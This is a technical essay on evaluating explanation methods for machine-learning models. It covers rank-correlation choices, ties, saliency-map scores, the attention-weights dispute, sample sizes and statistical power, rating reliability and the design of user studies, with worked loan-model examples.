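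The choice of *k* can determine which explanation scores higher. On feature agreement, A beats B when *k* is 1 or 2, they tie at 3, and B beats A at 4 or 5. Someone who chose *k* after seeing the scores could therefore make either explanation come out ahead. A large *k* also makes agreement hard to avoid. For one dataset, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features, so any two explanations had to share at least three.

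It is better to fix *k* in advance, based on how people will use the explanation. The data scientists said they typically look at the top 5 to 10 features. A loan-refusal notice lists only a few principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a US bank's proposed procedure that compares notices of a fixed length, and that length is an obvious choice for *k*. If no such number exists, the evaluator can compute the score for every *k* and average the results, but then the small contributions affect the score again.

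These conflicts also occur on real benchmarks. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) introduces an attribution method and tests it on data with known attributions. The method had the highest rho on every dataset, but LIME had a better top-*k* score on one linear task, and SHAP had a top-*k* score 0.001 higher on another. The tests covered only inputs that the model classified correctly, because the reference came from the rule behind the data and the model might use other features when it is wrong. This was a sensible precaution, but it leaves out the errors, which are often what people most want explained.

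Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that all the measures from Krishna and colleagues, including rho, depend only on order and sign. In their example, a linear model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and any explanation that gives both features positive values, with the larger value for the first, gets a perfect score. The same explanation would also get a perfect score if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature hardly matters in one of those models and matters almost as much as the first in the other. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the objection for groups of models that predict about equally well in different ways.

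Rawal and colleagues are right about these scores. With only two features, a squared error would help but Pearson's r would not, since a straight line fits any two points. They also complain that using a model's weights as the reference makes the same explanation ideal for every input. This is a problem with the reference, not the score, and using contributions relative to an average applicant avoids it because those contributions differ from one applicant to the next.

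### Signed or absolute values

C's rho, tau and r are all exactly 1 when computed on absolute values. But its signed contributions add up to 0.92, well above the 0.50 needed for a loan. If an applicant asked why the lender refused them, C would show that every feature had either helped or made no difference.

If the evaluator keeps the signs and ranks the features from most helpful to most harmful, debt comes last in the reference and second in C. C's rho drops to 0.43, its tau to 0.47 and its r to 0.25.

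Keeping the signs doesn't help A, however. Its rho stays at 0.77 while B's rises to 0.94, because debt now comes last in both B and the reference, so B is no longer penalized for ranking it above income. An absolute ranking orders the features by how much they mattered, while a signed ranking orders them by how far they pushed the score up or down. An evaluator who wants to know how much each feature mattered can rank by absolute values and report sign agreement alongside, which would have revealed the problem with C.

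A signed ranking also requires choosing which decision positive values support. Shanklin and colleagues define the model's score so that higher values mean more support for the decision being explained. For a refusal, this reverses the signs in the loan example, so debt (now 0.30) ranks first and income (now −0.40) ranks last. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026), which compares attributions for heart recordings with experts' marks, does the same for healthy patients. It then tries two versions, one that keeps only the evidence for the diagnosis and one that uses absolute values.

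Some methods give no direction, so *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses absolute values in one of its comparisons.

### Ties and near-zero features

Suppose the lender's model ignored age, postcode and phone type completely, and an explanation correctly gave all three a zero. Three of the 15 pairs would then be ties. The formula for tau counts a tie as neither concordant nor discordant, so this perfect explanation would score 12/15, or 0.80. A corrected version, tau-b, replaces the number of pairs in the denominator with

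√((N − Tₓ)(N − Tᵧ))

where *N* is the number of pairs, and *T*ₓ and *T*ᵧ are the numbers of tied pairs in the reference and the explanation. The perfect explanation then gets 12/√(12 × 12), which is 1.

The short formula for rho also assumes no ties. The usual remedy is to give tied features the average of the ranks they occupy and then apply Pearson's r to the ranks. Software that breaks ties by column order can produce meaningless scores. For example, if an explanation gives zero to the last three loan features and the reference keeps its original values of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.00, rho is 1 when the software breaks the ties in the table's order and 0.77 when it breaks them in the opposite order.

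Unimportant features affect rho much more when the input is long, and they can make it a poor measure of how well an explanation ranks the important features. In a 100-word review, for example, only three words might affect the model. If the reference and the explanation both give the other 97 exactly zero, rho is 0.999 even when the explanation reverses the order of the three important words. But if the 97 have tiny values, and their order in the explanation is unrelated to their order in the reference, an explanation that ranks the three important words perfectly has an expected rho of only 0.09.

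*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* deals with the inflated scores by leaving out features whose reference score is zero. This can hide a serious mistake, because an explanation may give a lot of weight to such a feature. *AGOP-IxG* measures the share of all attribution that goes to features whose true attribution is zero, which would catch this mistake. In the loan example, phone type is the only such feature, and it gets 3% of the total attribution in A and 1% in B.

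Another remedy is to give more weight to the top of the list. Rank-biased overlap compares the first feature in each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and averages the overlaps with weights that shrink at each step. A leads B on the first two comparisons and trails by smaller margins on the fourth and fifth, so A scores higher however fast the weights shrink. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports this measure together with rho and tau. *MCIR* (2026) uses tau-b for the complete ranking and a separate overlap score for the top *k*. Reporting the two separately seems better, because a reader can see whether a low score comes from the most important features.

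Near-ties can distort a rank correlation, because ranking turns a tiny gap between two values into a full step. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions of each image by their attribution and combines the ranks over a dataset. It then applies Pearson's r to the combined ranks, because Spearman's rho would rank them again. Spearman's rho gave similar trends in that case, so the problem isn't always serious.

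### Saliency maps

For an image, the reference is often a region, with every pixel either inside or outside it. There are three common ways to score a saliency map against that region.

Intersection over union requires a cut-off that turns the map into a set of highlighted pixels. The score is the number of pixels both highlighted and in the region, divided by the number that are highlighted, in the region, or both. The pointing game score is the proportion of images where the hottest pixel lies inside the region. The share of heat is the total heat inside the region divided by the total heat in the image.

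Suppose an object covers 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image. One heatmap spreads its heat evenly over half of the object. Another puts 10 units of heat on one object pixel and 1 unit on each of 40 background pixels.

| Score | Half of the object | One hot pixel and background |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union (any heat counts as highlighted) | 10/20 = 0.50 | 1/60 = 0.02 |
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit |
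| Share of heat inside the object | 10/10 = 100% | 10/50 = 20% |

The pointing game gives these maps the same score. The other two scores separate them, but only intersection over union penalises a map for leaving out half of the object. That makes it the better score when the model counts every pixel in the region equally, as in the colour-counting network that Zhang and colleagues built, because a map that omits half of those pixels is wrong. The share of heat is fairer when the region only shows where the evidence must be, as with a watermark or a geometric shape, because the model may use just part of it.

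The share of heat depends on the size of the region. A map with equal heat everywhere would score 20% here, the same as the map with one hot pixel. Such a map would have scored 40% in the image test by Zhou and colleagues where SHAP scored 69%.

Researchers also report the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It equals 2I/(1 + I), where *I* is the intersection over union, so the two measures always rank maps for a single image in the same order. The study of heart recordings reports both, along with Spearman's rho.

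Rho is a poor fit for a reference with only two values, because the marked points all tie with each other, and so do the unmarked ones. Even an explanation that ranked every marked point above every unmarked one could not reach 1. On a long recording, it would reach about 0.87 if the experts marked half of it, and 0.52 if they marked a tenth. That study also scored only the leads, or channels, that the expert marked. This keeps unmarked channels from distorting the result, but a method could highlight the wrong channel without lowering its score.

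If the reference gives each pixel its own value, the evaluator can compare the values directly. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), which is about maps that predict where people look, considers two ways to do this. Pearson's r penalises missing and surplus heat equally, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The similarity score scales both maps to a total of 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used the similarity score in their tests. It also works on tables, and gives 0.95 for A and 0.77 for B on the loan example.

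Ranking individual pixels is rarely a good idea, because a photograph has many thousands of pixels with almost the same attribution, and their order is mostly noise. Krishna and colleagues found a rho of 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP when the features were patches of similar pixels, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and another gradient method when the features were single pixels. These are different pairs of methods, so the patches may not account for the whole difference.

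### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers have also used rank correlation without ground truth, by treating one explanation method as the reference for another. The best-known case concerns attention weights, which later failed to identify the planted articles in Zhou and colleagues' beer reviews. In 2019, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights of text classifiers with two simple attribution methods. They found weak rank correlations and concluded that attention is not explanation. Others then modified the attention mechanism and cited higher correlations with attribution methods as evidence that attention had become more faithful.

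Both arguments assume that the attribution methods are right, or at least that they agree. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested whether five newer methods agree, using five datasets and two models. The models were DistilBERT, a small transformer, and a BiLSTM, an older design that reads text word by word.

On DistilBERT, the average tau between attention and the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. The other methods agreed no better with each other, with correlations from 0.00 to 0.29, apart from two pairs in which one method builds on the other. Even two versions of SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, had a tau of only 0.04 to 0.18. If low agreement disqualified attention, it would also disqualify the methods used to judge attention. Neely and colleagues advised researchers to stop evaluating attention by its agreement with other methods.

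The BiLSTM results are less favourable to attention. On two sets of film reviews, the five attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.44 to 0.97, while attention correlated with them at only 0.11 to 0.25. Some of the agreement among the five comes from similarities in how they calculate attributions, but LIME works quite differently from the other four and still agreed with them fairly well. Attention's low correlations are therefore some evidence against it, though the five methods could agree and all be wrong.

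Neely and colleagues also argue that similar explanations can have unrelated rankings. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", yet the average tau between their rankings was 0.01.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, attribute this to Kendall's tau and recommend Pearson's r instead. In their invented example, two explanations score the word "great" at 1.00 and 0.80 and rank six other words in opposite orders, all with scores of 0.06 or less. Tau is −0.43, which is clearly misleading. Pearson's r is 0.99, but that value depends almost entirely on the score for "great".

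They also found that r was higher than tau on real data and took this as support for r. Part of the gap arises because the two measures have different scales. For normally distributed data, an r of 0.64 corresponds to a tau of about 0.44, and on one dataset they found an r of 0.64 and a tau of 0.43 between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. On a set of long film reviews, the same two methods had an r of 0.60 and a tau of 0.28. Normally distributed data would give a tau of 0.41, so irrelevant words may well have lowered the tau for the reviews.

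Changing the correlation coefficient doesn't remove the disagreement, however. On DistilBERT, Pearson's r between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients was still only 0.20 to 0.27, and Neely and colleagues report similar results with r and tau. Jukić and colleagues increased agreement by training the model to keep the internal representations of different words distinct. This roughly doubled the average tau on two datasets, from 0.18 to 0.36 and from 0.15 to 0.33.

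Researchers still correlate methods with each other, but some now treat faithfulness as a separate question. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* computes the correlation (rho) between methods, then tests faithfulness by switching off features inside GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and measuring the change in its output. Neely and colleagues instead recommended checking whether explanations fit human intuition for the task. That would measure plausibility, so it can't replace the test they wanted to abandon.

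Neely and colleagues' main objection doesn't apply when the reference is a ground truth. If two methods disagree, either or both may be wrong, but an explanation that disagrees with a ground truth is wrong about whatever the reference measures. They accept this distinction, writing that without an external ground truth, rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar, and they planned to build toy data with one correct ranking.

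Their point about similar explanations does apply here. A has a rho of only 0.77 against a perfect reference because of three features that barely affect the score. The planted articles in the beer reviews raise a similar problem, because the reference doesn't determine how to rank them. A rank correlation over all the words would therefore penalise some explanations for no good reason.

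## How many cases a correlation needs

In the loan example, explanation A had a rho of 0.77 with the reference and explanation B had a rho of 0.83. How reliable these correlations are depends on how many cases they were calculated from, and therefore on what the researcher counts as one case (the unit of analysis). A study can contain thousands of ratings or pixels and still have very few independent cases.

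### What counts as one case

A's correlation of 0.77 has six cases, the features of one applicant, and measures how well one explanation orders them. In an instance-level correlation, each case is a whole explanation. For example, a lender could ask people to rate 100 refusal letters and check whether an automatic metric gives higher scores to the letters they prefer. In a system-level correlation, each case is a method of producing explanations. The lender would average the metric's scores and the people's ratings for each method, then check whether the two sets of averages put the methods in the same order.

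They can point in opposite directions. Suppose three methods each explain the same three refusals:

| | Refusal 1 | Refusal 2 | Refusal 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P: metric | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Method P: user rating | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Method Q: metric | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Method Q: user rating | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Method R: metric | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Method R: user rating | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

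The system-level correlation is 1, but the correlation among letters from any one method is −1. A lender could safely use this metric to choose a method, but if it used it to decide which of method P's letters to rewrite, it would start with the one users liked best.

"Instance-level" correlation can mean three things, as Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*. A researcher can pool all nine pairs of scores, which gives 0.6 here. They can also correlate across methods for each refusal and average the results, which gives 1, or correlate across refusals for each method and average those, which gives −1. Gao and colleagues compared these three groupings and the system-level one on 32 metrics for machine-written text, and found that different groupings ranked the metrics differently. Pooling with Pearson's r was the best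 at telling metrics apart, and system-level correlations were the worst. This is a good reason to collect scores for individual explanations, but not to always pool them, since the pooled 0.6 in the example would mislead both the lender choosing a method and the lender choosing letters to rewrite.

### Six features or 50,176 pixels

If an explanation put six features in a random order, all 720 possible orders would be equally likely. Of these, 37 have a rho of 0.77 or more and another 37 have −0.77 or less. The chance of a result at least as extreme as A's, known as the two-sided p-value, is 74/720, or 0.10. For B it is 42/720, or 0.058. Rho has to reach 0.89 before p falls below the usual 5% threshold. With Kendall's tau, both p-values are still above 5%, at 0.14 for A and 0.056 for B. This calculation is called a permutation test. When there are too many orders to list, software shuffles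 one of the rankings several thousand times and counts how often the correlation is at least as large.

One applicant therefore can't separate either explanation from chance. Six ranks just can't prove much, even for an explanation as accurate as A.

Images have the opposite problem. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, and if each were an independent case, a correlation of 0.01 would be significant. But neighbouring pixels usually have similar values in both the saliency map and the reference, so they aren't independent. Copying every pixel into a two-by-two block would quadruple the number of pixels without adding information. Something similar happens with Grad-CAM, a popular method. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* describes it as working from a network's last convolutional layer. In many networks that layer is a 7-by-7 grid, so software enlarges 49 numbers to fill the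 image.

In both situations, it is better to make the input the unit of analysis, computing one correlation per applicant or image and averaging them. Suppose ten applicants have rhos of 0.77, 0.94, 0.60, 0.83, 0.89, 0.43, 0.94, 0.71, 0.54 and 0.83. Only three of these would be significant alone, but the average of all ten is 0.75, more than five standard deviations above the average expected from random orders.

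The bootstrap shows how much this average depends on which applicants were in the test. Software draws ten applicants at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and records their average rho. It does this several thousand times and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages. The range of the remaining averages is a 95% confidence interval, here about 0.64 to 0.85. With only ten applicants, the interval tends to be slightly too narrow.

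Some statisticians object to averaging correlations because correlations aren't additive. One can instead average their Fisher transforms (explained below) and convert the result back, but this fails if any explanation has a correlation of 1, whose transform is infinite. The plain average is usually fine as long as the report calls it an average of correlations.

Adding applicants reduces only the uncertainty that comes from sampling applicants. If they all went through the same trained model, the result applies only to that model, however many applicants there were. A claim about how a method performs on a type of model needs several trained models, and the bootstrap should then resample models as well as inputs. Zhou and colleagues examined 70 networks in their watermark tests, which gave them this kind of evidence.

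### Three to five methods

Studies often compare only a few explanation methods, and a system-level correlation then has very few cases. Counting the possible orders gives the p-value for perfect agreement:

| Methods | Possible orders | Two-sided p for perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 |

With three or four methods, no rank correlation can be significant at the 5% level. With five, only a perfect match between the two rankings can be, since swapping two neighbouring methods raises the p-value to 0.083. Five is a realistic number, as Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested four saliency methods and an edge detector that ignores the model in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. An evaluator with five methods can still report that a metric's ranking nearly matched the users' ranking, but this describes those five methods and is weak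 evidence about any other method.

The ranking of the methods may also change from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters, treating each image as a rater. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. They found that metrics could be unreliable by such measures and warned against trusting the resulting rankings. The problem is most serious for someone judging a single saliency map. Averaging over 10,000 images may give a stable order even when alpha is low, because much of the variation cancels out.

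In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) calculated how uncertain system-level correlations are with more systems. They studied metrics for machine-written summaries, including ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a summary shares with one written by a person. With 16 systems and 100 documents, the 95% interval for ROUGE-2's system-level tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric might put more than 90% of pairs of systems in the right order, or fewer than half. With 58 systems and only 48 documents, the interval was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

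These intervals come from a bootstrap that draws both systems and documents. Drawing only documents treats the systems as fixed, which is right for a claim about those particular systems but too optimistic for a claim about new ones. To test this, Deutsch and colleagues split their systems and documents into halves, computed an interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. They repeated the test 1,000 times on each of three datasets:

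| How they computed the 95% interval | Share that contained the other half's system-level correlation |
|---|---|
| Drawing documents only | 58–70% |
| Drawing systems only | 76–81% |
| Drawing both | 82–98% |
| Fisher's formula | 72–87% |

They expected a good interval to contain the second half's correlation 95% of the time, so they preferred drawing both. That target is too strict. The second half has its own sampling error, so even an ideal 95% interval would do so only about 83% of the time. By that standard, drawing both is if anything too cautious, Fisher's formula does better than they thought, and drawing only documents still falls short. None of this helps a study with five methods, because a bootstrap sample of five contains, on average, only three or four different ones.

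### Fisher's formula

For correlations over explanations, a researcher can work out the necessary number in advance. Correlations don't follow a normal distribution, particularly near 1, but Fisher found a transformation that nearly fixes this:

z = arctanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

With *n* independent cases, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). To get a 95% interval, the researcher transforms r to z, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and transforms the two limits back. With 30 cases and an r of 0.5, z is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.192, so the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73. The metric could therefore be anything from almost worthless in practice to very good.

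The same approximation gives the number of cases for 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of a given size if it exists:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/arctanh(r))² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests* gives a quicker rule, 8/r², which it credits to Dunlap and Myers. This rule gives 32 cases for an r of 0.5, 89 for 0.3 and 800 for 0.1, slightly more than the full formula.

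The standard error is different for rank correlations. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, recommend √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)) for Spearman's rho and √(0.437/(n − 4)) for Kendall's tau. Putting these into the power calculation gives approximately:

| Size of the coefficient | Cases for Pearson's r | Cases for Spearman's rho | Cases for Kendall's tau |
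|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 32 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 89 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 783 | 787 | 345 |

A tau takes fewer cases to detect than an r of the same size, but for normally distributed data an r of 0.5 corresponds to a tau of only 0.33, which takes about 33 cases to detect. An evaluator who expects an r of 0.5 but uses the row for a tau of 0.5 will collect fewer than half the cases they need.

Bonett and Wright consider the correction for tau accurate only when tau is below 0.8, and the one for rho only when rho is below 0.95. They cite advice to use Fisher's interval for Pearson's r only with 25 or more cases, and a finding that the version for tau works reasonably well with more than 10 cases. Extreme values can make the interval for Pearson's r badly wrong, and Bonett and Wright suggest a rank correlation when the data are far from normal.

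Estimating a correlation precisely takes far more cases than showing that it differs from zero. Bonett and Wright calculated that estimating a correlation of 0.5 with a confidence interval 0.2 wide requires 219 cases for Pearson's r and 246 for Spearman's rho. An evaluator needs that kind of precision to call a metric a good substitute for user ratings, because a correlation that differs from zero can still be weak.

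Correlations in the same study can differ greatly in precision if they are computed over different numbers of cases. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) had people and a language model rate 300 passages that other models had written to fill gaps in stories. For fluency, rho between the model's ratings and one person's was 0.64, with an interval of about 0.56 to 0.71 if the passages are treated as independent. They also compared automatic metrics with quality ratings over 20 models. With only 20 cases, a tau of 0.30 would have an interval from −0.01 to 0.56.

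### A study with 2,004 ratings and 25 cases

The user study that Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* was large but had few cases. They recruited 167 people online, and each person rated 12 counterfactuals, which makes 2,004 sets of ratings. They compared these ratings with seven automatic metrics, such as the number of features changed, and found that most correlations were weak.

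A metric gives each counterfactual one score, no matter how many people rate it. Liedeker and colleagues studied 85 counterfactuals: 30 about whether a mushroom is poisonous, 30 about obesity levels and 25 about heart disease. They correctly averaged the roughly 24 ratings of each counterfactual and used the counterfactual as the unit of analysis, so *n* was 25 or 30 for each dataset. If they had treated all 2,004 ratings as independent, a correlation as small as 0.05 would have been significant.

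They state that samples of 25 and 30 give 80% power to detect an r of 0.5 or more. The power at r = 0.5 is approximately the standard normal probability below arctanh(0.5) × √(n − 3) − 1.96. This gives 81% with 30 cases, so the claim holds for that sample. With 25 cases it gives about 73%, and power reaches 80% only at an r of about 0.54. They call their correlations Pearson's in one place and rank-based in another. If they used Spearman's rho, the power would be about 77% with 30 cases and 68% with 25.

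The error is small, but the low power for medium correlations is a bigger concern. For a correlation of 0.4, power is about 60% with 30 cases and 51% with 25. For 0.3, it is 36% and 31%. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a metric good enough to replace human ratings would show a large correlation, and that anything below 0.3 is of little practical use. That is reasonable, and they acknowledge that smaller effects would need larger samples. But correlations between 0.3 and 0.5 might still be useful, and the study could easily miss them in any one dataset.

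Combining all 85 counterfactuals would give an r of 0.10 an interval of −0.12 to 0.31, which is good evidence against a strong overall relationship. But a combined correlation can hide relationships that run in opposite directions in different datasets, so it can't replace the correlations for each dataset.

More participants would have made the average ratings more precise but would not have added cases. More counterfactuals would have helped more, but the study already used every valid one the method found for heart disease. That dataset has only 303 records, of which 60 were in the test set, and the method found a valid counterfactual for 25 of those. A larger dataset, or rotating which records serve as the test set, would have provided more counterfactuals.

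The counterfactuals weren't fully independent, because each participant rated one of 20 fixed batches. If a batch happened to get generous raters, all its counterfactuals would have had higher average ratings. A mixed-effects model, which estimates separate effects for participants and explanations, can account for this and use every rating without treating each as an independent case.

### Unreliable scores

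Power calculations like these apply to the correlation a study can observe, which is usually smaller than the true one. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that would reappear if someone repeated the measurement. If two scores have reliabilities R₁ and R₂,

observed r = true r × √(R₁ × R₂)

Suppose a metric has a reliability of 0.9, because it samples a few random changes to the input, and the average user ratings have a reliability of 0.4. A true correlation of 0.6 then appears as 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.36, which raises the number of cases needed to detect it from about 19 to about 58. A metric that tracked users' opinions perfectly would show a correlation of 0.6.

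Liedeker and colleagues report that individual participants agreed little with each other and that their average ratings had higher but still modest reliability. They give no reliability figures, but their other results allow a rough guess. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, had a standard deviation across counterfactuals of 0.17 for mushrooms, 0.20 for heart disease and 0.27 for obesity. If one person's rating of a counterfactual typically differs from the average by 0.7, the average of 24 ratings has a standard error of about 0.14, and the reliability is roughly 0.3 for mushrooms, 0.5 for heart disease and 0.7 for obesity. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.27 in the mushroom data, where the study had little chance of detecting it. Because the 0.7 is an assumption, these figures show only that unreliable ratings could have seriously weakened the correlations,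 and the actual reliabilities would need to be published to show whether they did.

Dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂) undoes the weakening but also magnifies the uncertainty. With 30 cases, an observed correlation of 0.36 has an interval from 0.00 to 0.64. If √(R₁ × R₂) is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 0.6, with an interval from 0.00 to 1.06, and the upper end is above 1, the largest possible correlation. It makes sense to report both the observed and corrected values, along with the two reliabilities.

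If the number of ratings is fixed, spreading them over more explanations usually gives more power. With the same true correlation of 0.6 and the same reliabilities, 28 explanations with 24 ratings each give a power of about 47%. Using 56 explanations with 12 ratings each lowers the reliability of the averages from 0.4 to 0.25 and the observed correlation from 0.36 to 0.28, but raises the power to about 57%.

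### Narrow ranges of quality

A correlation also shrinks when the explanations are all about equally good, because there are smaller differences to detect. If a metric and the ratings have a correlation of 0.6 over a wide range of explanations, and a study includes only explanations from the middle, so that the metric's standard deviation is half as large, the correlation falls to about 0.35, even though the metric is no worse.

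*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from scoring 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics. One metric, monotonicity, can only be 0 or 1, and the slightest noise makes it 0. It was 0 most of the time, could hardly separate the methods, and had no correlation with the other faithfulness metrics. A score that barely varies can't correlate with anything, so a low correlation of this kind doesn't show that two metrics disagree about the methods.

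A narrow range of ratings probably affected Liedeker and colleagues' results too. All their counterfactuals came from one method and changed the model's prediction, and the average ratings were close together. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in research on machine-written text, where metrics were better at identifying poor systems than at separating medium from good ones.

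Researchers can widen the range of quality on purpose. Deutsch and colleagues compared two sets of ratings for summaries of news articles. One research team had picked summaries at random, and another had picked some from each level of automatic scores. The second set produced generally higher correlations with narrower intervals. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that its mix of good and bad summaries made scoring easier, and they consider the random set more realistic. For explanations, adding a few random attributions would have a similar effect. This would help test whether a metric can distinguish nonsense from real explanations. It would be misleading if the metric is meant for choosing between two good methods, because a few terrible explanations can produce a high correlation even when the metric can't rank the others at all. The evaluator should use the range of quality expected in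 practice, and also report the correlation without the deliberately bad examples.

### Many correlations at once

Liedeker and colleagues calculated 126 correlations, comparing seven metrics with five rating questions and their average on three datasets. If no metric were related to any rating, about six correlations would still be significant at the 5% level. People who found an explanation satisfying also tended to find it plausible, so a metric that correlates with one rating by chance is likely to correlate with others too. Several significant correlations for the same metric are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent results.

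The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 126 tests, the threshold is 0.0004, and a correlation across 30 cases has to reach about 0.6. Liedeker and colleagues mark results with p-values below 0.05, apparently without a correction, but their strongest correlation, 0.64 in size, would still pass. The Bonferroni correction is too strict when so many of the tests overlap. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

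Running fewer tests is better. The five rating questions were so closely related that one combined score captured most of what they measured. The researchers could have named that score in advance as the main outcome, which would have left 21 tests, one for each of the seven metrics on each of the three datasets.

Choosing the best of several metrics causes a similar problem. With 25 cases and seven metrics that are independent of each other and of the ratings, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.34 in absolute value, and there would be a 30% chance that at least one is significant. A researcher who chooses the best metric this way should measure its correlation again on new explanations before reporting it.

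To claim that one metric matches users better than another, a researcher has to test the difference between their correlations with the users' ratings. It isn't enough that one correlation is significant and the other is not. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which puts both metrics on the same scale, then repeatedly swaps their scores for each item with a probability of one half and recalculates the difference between the correlations. The p-value is the proportion of repetitions that produce a difference larger than the real one. In their simulations, this test detected differences more often than a bootstrap did, and the Williams test, a traditional formula, detected none. Two metrics can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, because both correlations use the same human ratings and so share much of their error.

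## Designing a user study with non-experts

A researcher planning a user study first has to decide what participants will do, because an explanation could help people predict the loan model's decisions without helping them catch its mistakes.

### Choosing the task

For the loan model, the usual tasks look like this:

| Task | What participants see | What they answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
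| Forward simulation | A new application, plus explanations to learn from | Will the model grant this loan? | Whether they can predict the model |
| Predicting the effect of a change | The refusal, its explanation, and the same application with average debt | Will the model grant it now? | Whether they know what would change the decision |
| Spotting errors | An application, the model's decision and its explanation | Is the model right about this person? | Whether they know when to overrule the model |
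| Choosing a model | Explanations of several decisions by two models | Which model should the lender use? | Whether they notice that a model relies on the wrong things |
| Rating | The refusal and its explanation | How clear or satisfying is it, from 1 to 7? | Their opinion of the explanation |

Predicting the effect of a change is closest to what a refused applicant needs. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking participants what they would change, but this question can have many right answers. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead edited the input themselves and asked participants to predict the new output, which is easier to run with many people.

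Spotting errors requires knowledge that lay people may not have. Someone who doesn't know how often people with large debts repay their loans could do badly even with an excellent explanation, so this task suits credit officers better. Choosing a model requires less expertise, because anyone can object to a model whose explanations often include postcode.

Ratings measure how plausible people find an explanation. Asking them which of two explanations is better avoids the problem that some people give everything a 6 and others a 3, but their answer is still an opinion.

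### How the task and the model's accuracy change the result

The best evidence that the task matters comes from studies of saliency maps. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024; journal version 2025) reviews 68 user studies. Of the 47 that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because many studies found different effects in different conditions.

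Müller separates tasks about the model, such as predicting its output or finding its biases, from tasks about the image, such as classifying it with the model's help. Saliency maps helped more often with tasks about the model. They rarely helped people classify images, even when the participants were doctors looking at medical scans. In one exception, people who saw saliency maps while learning to distinguish similar categories did better on a later test.

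Even studies that use the same task can produce different results. Müller describes three experiments from 2022 in which Colin and colleagues asked participants to predict the model's output. Saliency maps helped when the model relied on a bias and when it correctly distinguished similar leaves. They didn't help when it kept confusing two species of fox, probably because the maps looked almost the same whichever species it chose. A saliency map shows where the important evidence is, but not how the model interpreted it. Similarly, a list of the features that influenced a loan decision can show an applicant that debt mattered, but not how much of it to pay off.

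Whether saliency maps help also depends on whether the model is right. In tasks about the model, they helped mostly when the model was wrong, while in tasks about the image they helped only when the model was right. In one medical study, they helped doctors recognise a disease when it was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

Several studies in the review found that saliency maps made people agree with the model more often without making them more accurate. That alone can change a study's result. If an explanation raises agreement from 80% to 90%, for right and wrong decisions alike, the participants' accuracy at judging the decisions changes as follows:

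| Share of the model's decisions that are right | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 26% |

The explanation has the same effect on people in every row, but it looks helpful, useless or harmful depending on which cases the researcher picked. Researchers should therefore report results separately for the model's right and wrong decisions.

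Müller's percentages are a poor guide to how well saliency maps work in general. The review included studies of any quality, only 53% of them reported a statistical analysis of performance, and the counts don't reflect the size of each effect. The differences between tasks are more useful, because researchers can use them to decide which conditions to control.

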